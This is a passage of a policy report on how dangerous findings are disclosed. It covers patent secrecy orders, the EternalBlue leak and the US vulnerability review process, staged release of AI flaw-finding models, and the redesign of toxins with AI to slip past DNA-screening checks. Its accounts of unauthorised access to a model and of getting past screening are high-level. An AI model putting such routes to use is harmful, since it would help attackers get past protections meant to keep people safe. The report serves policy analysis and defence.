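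The order binds the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention. It lasts a year in peacetime, but the government can keep renewing it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest orders only prohibit export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure. Inventors can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce, though they may not know the reasons for it. They can also claim compensation, but the Defense Department received only 29 claims between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders.

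At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists publishes in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had obtained 356 new orders in the previous 12 months, nearly three times as many as the year before. The NSA asked for two of them. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, an online video, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 orders on private inventors that year.

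An AI company that finds an attack on a cipher can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Certicom did seek patents on ways to exploit Dual_EC, but a company that only wants to warn people has little reason to apply for one.

President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. This includes findings made under a government contract and findings that draw on classified material. The order does not automatically cover findings that a company makes with its own model and money, though the company could bring them under the order by signing an agreement that gives the government control of the results.

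Nuclear weapons are the main exception. As Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies certain information about them as soon as anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1980, the House committee found "no shred of evidence" that ideas in cryptography had the same status.

Current export control rules largely exempt unclassified information that its owner has published without restrictions. Before publication, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a colleague abroad, or even with a foreign employee in the United States. This could slow work on a codebreaking finding in a laboratory with international staff. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford University, ranked export controls above secrecy orders and prepublication screening among the powers the US government was likely to use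 on AI for national security.

The First Amendment limits all of these powers. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and held that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption" against it. Earlier judges had allowed for narrow exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later after a newspaper published similar information. A court might allow another exception for a practical attack on the encryption that banks use, but a general warning that an encryption method is weak would be much harder to suppress.

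Courts have hardly considered whether secrecy orders are constitutional. Nestor found essentially one serious challenge, by the inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles. The Air Force got their free-speech claim dismissed by arguing that the order had been lifted and the harm was over. An order's secrecy makes it hard to challenge while it is in force, and the inventor may have lost the right to sue by the time it ends.

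The government therefore has no clear power to demand a first look at every codebreaking result from a private company's AI model. Reuters could not establish how the government would impose the review rules the NSA was considering in December 2026, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

### Did voluntary review work better than compulsion?

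Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that voluntary review was "really the best anyone has been able to come up with". Researchers submitted dozens of papers without a court order, and the NSA settled its two early objections by agreement. The secrecy orders on Davida and the Israeli inventors, by contrast, drew attention to the work they were meant to hide. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review also concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology enough to harm security.

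But compulsion sometimes worked. Export controls kept strong encryption out of many products for years, as the NSA wanted, although this left ordinary users less safe. Secrecy orders may also be more effective than they look, because the public mostly hears about the ones that inventors fight. The thousands still in force are weak evidence either way, since most cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who had already accepted secrecy.

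The voluntary scheme may have run smoothly because little was at stake. Inman later said that foreign governments and companies adopted the new encryption much more slowly than he had feared. By 2014 he had changed his mind, and told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now have asked how quickly researchers could get their systems into use to protect companies' information.

Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography was unusually well suited to prepublication review because it had only a few dozen researchers and an agency that understood their work. But the scheme still depended on the researchers who made the important discoveries being American. The closest thing to the breakthrough the NSA feared was differential cryptanalysis, which IBM had kept secret since 1974. Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel, published it in 1990.

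## Software flaws and the rules on who is told

The NSA's voluntary review scheme dealt with a few dozen cryptography papers a year. People find tens of thousands of software flaws a year, so governments and companies have had to write general rules about who is told. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. The NSA kept a zero-day in Windows secret for more than five years before losing control of it.

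### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Windows miscalculated how much memory one kind of message needed, so an attacker could send a message that overran the space and planted their own instructions, without the recipient clicking anything.

Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* relays a *Washington Post* account of how the NSA handled the flaw and the tool that exploited it. Early versions of the tool crashed so many target computers that staff nicknamed it "EternalBlueScreen". A senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One employee recalled the fear that a target would discover the tool and use it against the Department of Defense.

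In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Fortune (2017) reported that the group was widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. According to a former official, the Obama administration then decided that the NSA should warn the affected companies, because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value. It is unclear when Microsoft was told, but Schneier (2017), in *Entries Tagged "NSA"*, puts the warning in early 2017, months after the first leak.

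Microsoft cancelled its February security update, something it had never done before, and released a patch for the flaw on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. By the usual standards of coordinated disclosure this was a success, because the patch was available a month before the exploit was public.

Many people had still not installed the patch on 12 May, 59 days after its release, when a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. SC Magazine reported that it infected more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. Hospitals turned patients away. Britain's health department later estimated that the attack had cost the National Health Service £92 million and led to the cancellation of about 19,000 appointments.

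NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) reported that it exploited the same flaw. It also collected passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could let it into patched ones on the same network. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion.

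Old equipment explains only a little of this. Microsoft did not offer a free patch for Windows XP until WannaCry had begun, but the security company Kaspersky found that nearly all the infected machines ran Windows 7, whose users could have installed the patch in March. Large organisations often test updates for weeks before installing them, and few knew this one was urgent. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, praised the NSA for warning Microsoft but complained that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. Such a warning would have alerted attackers too, though the most dangerous ones already had the tool.

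Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Had the NSA reported the flaw five years earlier, most computers in use in 2017 would probably have had the fix. The NSA would also have lost whatever it learned with the tool in those years, and outsiders cannot judge how valuable that was.

### Using a secret can give it away

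Schneier's 2017 summary noted that nobody else had independently discovered four of five serious Windows zero-days the NSA had held. Two years later, Symantec's *Buckeye* complicated what had looked like good evidence for the "nobody but us" judgement. The Buckeye hacking group, which Axios links to China, had been using a version of an NSA back door since 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The group installed the back door by exploiting two Windows flaws. One was among the four in Schneier's summary, though it was not the flaw behind EternalBlue.

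Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the NSA leaked the tools by using them, and Buckeye did not rediscover them independently. A software attack has to reach the target's machine, where a careful defender can record it. Codebreakers who intercept a message can attack the cipher on their own computers, where the sender can't see them do it. A mathematical weakness may therefore stay secret through years of use that would expose a software flaw, as long as its holders only read messages and do not forge signatures.

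### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report the flaws it knows about. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. Officials denied the report and revealed the process to show that they normally disclosed such flaws. But Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that the full process had not operated in its first years. The NSA had been conducting its own internal reviews of the flaws it knew about, including during part of the time EternalBlue was in use.

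The review board brings together agencies that attack computers and agencies that protect them. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Energy, Treasury and Commerce. The NSA also runs the board's secretariat. No member represents the public or the companies whose products contain the flaws.

An agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the vendor. If the board withholds the flaw, it reviews the decision each year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option,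 such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the current charter, makes disclosure the default unless there is a demonstrable, overriding reason to use the flaw. Its review board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and whether attackers could work out the flaw by studying the patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, including whether agencies have another way to get the same information. It must also consider how relations with industry and foreign governments would change if the secret came out.

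These are sensible questions, but the charter has no formula for combining the answers. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even vendors struggle to estimate the risk. They may know their direct customers but not who has built the code into medical devices or banking machines.

Agencies do not have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it under similar terms, though they must still tell the board's chair about it. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to several customers will usually insist on such an agreement, so the exemption covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have.

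The latest published count comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these had gone through the process in earlier years without being disclosed. The office published no figure for flaws withheld. The U.S. Congress also requires it to publish how many of the disclosed flaws vendors patched, but the office said the intelligence agencies do not collect this information.

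Officials have claimed that the process leads to disclosure more than 90% of the time. The government disclosed 29 flaws for the first time in 2023, so if that rate held for new submissions that year, the board withheld about three. Nobody outside can check this, and the percentage leaves out exempted flaws. The three could also matter more than the other 29 if they were among the most damaging. Only the reporting duty is set by law, so a president can change the rest of the process without Congress's approval.

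### Does it cover a weakness in mathematics?

The VEP probably covers mathematical weaknesses like the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, but not plainly.

The 2017 charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of flaws in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include a weak encryption method. Under a special rule for cryptography, an agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function must report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the board. The NSA, which might gain most from exploiting the flaw, therefore presents the case to the other agencies.

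The rest of the procedure fits badly. The seven-day deadline is meant for cases with one vendor to notify, but the board would be choosing between a public warning and a set of private briefings. Annual reviews are also too slow when adversaries may be recording messages to decrypt later.

The charter's wording does not exclude flaws reported by a company, and an earlier U.S. government policy (2015) expressly mentions flaws that the private sector has disclosed to the government. But the charter makes an exception for agreements that limit what the government may do with a finding, and a company could share its finding under such an agreement. More importantly, the process binds only the government. It does not require a company to report what its AI model has found, or prevent the company from telling everyone.

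### Reporting duties in China and the European Union

Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2021 require companies that sell network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Few companies can write and distribute a patch in that time, so the ministry often learns of flaws while users are still exposed. The rules also forbid researchers to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

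In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, which also runs hacking operations. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules were probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits, but neither Microsoft nor the two researchers linked a particular attack to a particular mandatory report.

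In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program built into much of the world's business software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. Security researchers elsewhere would call that normal good practice, but China's industry ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

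The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their product only once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other member states, though it can delay this if sharing the information would be dangerous.

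When the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments might use the reports for spying, and that a store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves. The law covers only exploited flaws, which reduces both dangers because at least one attacker already has the information. The EU rules would not have covered the December 2026 findings, because no one had reported attacks and an AI laboratory does not manufacture the products that use a weak cipher. The Chinese rules also cover only flaws in products, but after the Log4j affair a Chinese laboratory might think it unwise to rely on that limit.

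### Giving defenders the model first

In 2026 AI companies began to release flaw-finding tools in stages. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to the Linux Foundation and to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, but did not put the model on sale. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also had access, and that more than 99% of the flaws found by then had no patch.

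When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs the model on its own code, the first people to learn of a flaw are the ones who can fix it, and nobody has to decide whom to brief. A government given early knowledge of the flaw can exploit it but cannot repair it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox by running the model itself, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had fixed fewer than a tenth as many with an older model two versions earlier.

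The difference is smaller in practice, because a partner can use the model to search other people's software for flaws. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, relayed reports in the spring that the NSA was using Mythos. An agency with access can look for whatever flaws it likes without waiting for a company to report them. The newsletter also cited a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos through a contractor. A leak of a single flaw exposes one product, but someone with access to the model can keep finding new flaws.

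Early access would also help less with a mathematical weakness than with a coding mistake. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that let an attacker forge the certificates that identify websites. The library's maintainers could fix the flaw themselves because it was in their code, not in the signature method.

OpenAI set different limits on access. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The company planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This plan gives more people a useful model, but safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers who may make the same requests. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work.

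### Who was left out

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first Glasswing group, as S&P Global noted. Anthropic briefed the US Treasury, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the Bank of England about the model, but the European Central Bank got no equivalent briefing, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Euronext carried a report that euro-zone banks had no access while their supervisor was telling them to strengthen their defences against such models.

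The White House also influenced these choices. The Next Web reported that it spent several weeks blocking a plan to add about 70 organisations, at a time when no European government had access. CEPA, a think tank, argued that leaving Europe out was rational because European regulation would have exposed Anthropic to strict scrutiny, Europe lacked AI expertise, and Washington distrusted its allies. Those reasons may explain the decision, but they did not make European hospitals and banks any less exposed to software flaws. These institutions would benefit when Microsoft repaired Windows, but not when the flaw was in software that only they used.

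Access to Mythos widened in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA was about to get access. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, and that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

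In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. The signatories wanted AI companies to share their most capable models with defenders during major attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* pointed out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

### How many flaws were repaired

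Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but there is no public total for how many they have repaired. More is known about open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched this code itself, and outside security firms checked many of the results before the maintainers received private reports. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

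Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early totals, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 90-day period for flaws reported by 22 May had ended by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch in November. The true position may be somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports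 and stopped counting them. However, a patch protects only those who install it, as EternalBlue showed.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them, so the people told first could not always use their head start.

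Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company does publish a ledger with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding. When it later releases the details, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that it matches the original entry. Until then, the hash reveals nothing attackers can use. But Garrity (2026), who tracks the programme for the security company VulnCheck, noted that the ledger had gone about three months without an update. The ledger also cannot show whether an attacker found a flaw before the software's maintainer repaired it.

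Repairs went faster where the people searching owned the code. Business customers used a scanning tool from Anthropic to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release, over 20 times the number of known open-source patches at that point. They could change their own software as soon as they found a flaw, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

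## AI-designed toxins and the repair of DNA screening

Mozilla could repair the flaws that an AI model found in Firefox because it owned the code. Researchers who used AI to find dangers in chemistry and biology depended on other people for a repair, if one was possible at all. A small drug company that discovered its software could design poisons had no one who could fix the problem, and published a warning in 2022. In 2023 a group at Microsoft found that redesigned toxins could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders. The group told suppliers privately, helped repair the checks, and waited until October 2025 to publish the full study.

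### Forty thousand candidate poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how such software might be misused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company's scientists had never considered the question. To explore it, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had their model, which normally avoids toxic molecules, look for them instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. It predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

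Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list, and they never made or tested any of the molecules.

Weapons specialists heard about the work first, at the 2021 conference hosted by Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez and Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, became co-authors of the paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2022. The researchers withheld details of their method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. They also briefed the White House science office.

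Coordinated disclosure would have been difficult here because no single vendor could patch all the software. Many companies used similar models, and some of the software was free. The researchers could at least warn other drug designers of the danger. They admitted that withholding details offered limited protection, since they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

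Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, was less convinced that they had demonstrated one, because past programmes had repeatedly found that ideas that seemed possible in theory failed in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate the software by vetting users and limiting what they could ask for, as the researchers proposed.

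Other critics thought the authors' remedies were too modest. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that good intentions and better training would not be enough without attention to the social conditions in which scientists work. The invitation supports this point, because the company had worked on neurotoxins for years without anyone prompting it to think about misuse.

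Four years later, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, noted that the experiment had shown how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model towards harm, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. The warning did not depend on the molecules, so the researchers could warn people without publishing a recipe.

### How redesigned proteins got past the checks

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their order, or sequence, determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually buys the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier. Many suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare the requested DNA with sequences from known toxins and dangerous microbes.

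This comparison works well when a dangerous protein looks like one already on the list. AI design tools can propose a different sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biology and wondered whether a toxin redesigned this way would get past the suppliers' screening. His colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available tools to generate thousands of versions of the poison ricin.

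Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that Horvitz approached the heads of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Both agreed to run the sequences through their screening software, which missed almost all of them. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN makes screening software, saw the same result with 10,000 altered versions of a toxin.

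The researchers then expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. They generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand variants of each, roughly 70,000 in all. Because they did not want to make the proteins, they used other software to predict which variants would keep the original shape and so were most likely to work. They then ran the variants through four screening tools before and after repair.

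### Who heard, and when

After the suppliers confirmed the problem, Horvitz and Wittmann showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, including White House biosecurity officials. One of them, Greg McKelvey, told Horvitz at the workshop, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff and organised the work like a response to a zero-day software vulnerability, with a small team from the affected companies working privately on a patch.

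Beal asked whom the team could safely tell. They decided to include people who already had the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within hours. If somebody was already in the room, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This was realistic, because the design tools were public and a secret about how to use them was unlikely to last for decades. The team also needed a fast repair more than perfect secrecy.

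| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Two suppliers, then White House officials and a few workshop participants | Redesigned ricin could pass the checks |
| The following months | Makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists | Results for more proteins, and how well the repairs worked |
| About July 2024 | Members of an international consortium of DNA suppliers | The weakness, and where to get repaired software |
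| December 2024 | The public | A preliminary paper without many of the details |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science* | A fuller paper, with the most sensitive material available only on request |

Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within a week or two. It took longer to find out whether a patch that caught altered ricin would also catch other altered proteins. The group worked confidentially for 10 months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

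Because of the wait, most members of the suppliers' consortium heard about the weakness about nine months after Twist did, and any that relied on unrepaired software remained exposed without knowing it. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, said members were grateful that the news came with a solution they could use immediately. He is not a neutral judge, since his company was among the first to know. But telling dozens of competing firms earlier would have increased the risk of a leak before most of them could do anything about the weakness.

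Microsoft first told companies that could repair the weakness. Soon afterwards it brought in officials, who offered advice but did not control the repair. In December 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before anyone else.

### What the repair still missed

GlobalSpec reported that the repaired tools caught 97% of the variants the researchers considered most dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have worked. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said that turning an AI-generated sequence into a useful quantity of toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the variants might be impractical to make. He still thought society should act before AI made the laboratory work easier too.

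Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In a laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found signs that current design tools may not be good enough to change a sequence enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein working. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the four repaired tools a harder test, using incomplete pieces of redesigned genes. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both improved.

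Suppliers have to investigate false alarms, which costs money and delays legitimate research, so a tool that flagged every order would be useless even though it would catch every toxin.

The 2026 study also found that all the tools became less reliable as the redesigned pieces became less similar to the originals. Better design tools could therefore make the present repair obsolete. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, proposed that screening software instead predict what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and Wheeler's group found that no such system was ready for use. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the original study every six months, because its AI tools were two years old by the time it was published.

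Suppliers have begun to prepare for this. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium that, since the weakness Microsoft found, has handled at least one more possible weakness reported by a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The consortium has written data-sharing agreements modelled on those in cybersecurity and is setting up a permanent group, so that whoever finds the next weakness will know whom to contact.

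### A gatekeeper for the data

The team spent far longer deciding what to publish than repairing the software. Wittmann estimated that the decision took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything published so that others could check the work and build better defences. Others thought the possible consequences were so terrible that nobody should ever share such information.

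*Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, according to The Tech. Reviewers asked for some of the details the authors had left out. Horvitz's group then proposed that a third party hold the sensitive material and decide who could see it. They brought the idea to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, and the journal accepted the plan. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement.

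The authors asked how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with what that person could already get. They sorted the material they were worried about into three tiers:

- the redesigned protein sequences;
- the same sequences together with a record of which ones the software had caught;
- the computer code that produced them.

A researcher who wants access tells IBBIS their name, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose what they receive. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said that most people with a legitimate reason should get access. Rejected applicants will receive a list of reasons and can reply to it, unlike George Davida, who got no such explanation with his secrecy order in 1978.

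IBBIS can also release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation is supposed to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Wittmann and Wheeler's group used the same arrangement for the data from their 2026 study.

The separation let the authors publish more. Alexanian pointed out that the *Science* paper restored a lot of information missing from the 2024 version. But IBBIS is not entirely independent of the study, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft provided the money. The endowment at least means that IBBIS does not have to please Microsoft every year to keep the programme going.

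Some scientists worry about such controls becoming common. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a writer at the University of Virginia, considers how a proposed system of security levels for biological data would have worked early in the pandemic. In an emergency, a committee that takes weeks to approve a request could delay a vaccine. The controls on Microsoft's data are much narrower, and a vaccine developer is unlikely to need a collection of altered toxins.

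*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American non-profit NTI, would extend access controls from data to the tools themselves. NTI argues that this would also make it possible to oversee how people use the tools. Jaime Yassif, who supports such controls, acknowledges that nobody has settled how broad the controls must be to stop malicious users. Controls on future tools would not restrict the ones Wittmann used, which people can already download.

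### Suppliers who do not screen

Repaired software helps only if suppliers use it. The consortium that Diggans chairs has more than 40 members in 10 countries, but membership is voluntary. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) noted that companies had to show they could screen orders when they joined, but did not have to pass another test later.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a think-tank report, estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that screening can work with less than full coverage as long as criminals cannot tell which suppliers screen. This creates another disclosure problem, because a public list of companies that don't screen would put pressure on them but would also show criminals which suppliers to use.

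Some laboratories can avoid suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine. Diggans said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the US government encourages the makers of these machines to check their customers. This is a weaker safeguard than checking each order, because a buyer who passes the check once can keep using the machine.

Governments have started to use rules and funding to close these gaps. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* lists Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU among the governments that have put forward guidance or legislation. A 2024 American framework would direct federal research money to suppliers that screen, but officials were rewriting it by the time Microsoft's study came out. On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter,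 reproduced in HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). They also wanted the law to cover equipment that makes DNA, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

### Would this work for encryption?

Microsoft could protect a large part of the DNA synthesis market by briefing a few companies. When Twist updated its software, every order it received went through the new check, and its customers did not have to install anything. Similarly, a handful of browser and cloud companies could protect a lot of web traffic from a weakness in encryption. But they could not replace the encryption in hospital equipment, cars or power stations, so the owners of those systems would need to hear about the weakness too.

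Like a mathematical weakness in encryption, a flaw in DNA screening can affect many systems at once. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi observe that screening tools tend to share flaws because they rely on the same biological knowledge. But the screening companies could adjust their method within weeks, far faster than anyone could replace an encryption method everywhere, so they did not have to keep the weakness secret for as long.

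Biology also has a physical checkpoint. Alexanian noted that a dangerous design cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein or microbe, which gives suppliers a chance to refuse. A codebreaker who has recorded an encrypted message needs only a method and enough computing power to read it. If the attack needs a lot of computing power, companies that rent out computers might notice a suspicious customer, but a government with its own machines would not need to rent any.

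Officials who heard about the screening flaw had no obvious reason to want it left open. A codebreaking agency might want a flaw in encryption left open, so its advice on when to repair the flaw would be harder to trust. Governments would also find it harder to agree on a neutral gatekeeper for the secret.

A body like IBBIS could still let selected cryptographers examine an attack while hiding it from everyone else, but its task would be harder. The sequences and code that IBBIS holds save some work for anyone trying to reproduce the research, whereas an expert may need only a few pages of mathematics to reproduce an attack on a cipher. IBBIS also took charge of its data after suppliers had repaired most of the weakness. An attack on encryption that people still used would be much more valuable to a thief.

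## Attacks on encryption that Anthropic published in 2026

Microsoft's group worked in confidence for 10 months because DNA suppliers needed to repair their software. The codebreaking results that Anthropic published in 2026 required no such repairs. In July it released an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was not yet in use, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES. In November it released a quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which would take more computing resources than anyone could ever have. Selected experts learned of the results before publication each time. This went smoothly in July, but in November rumours and a guessed title reached the public before the papers did.

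### A symmetry in HAWK

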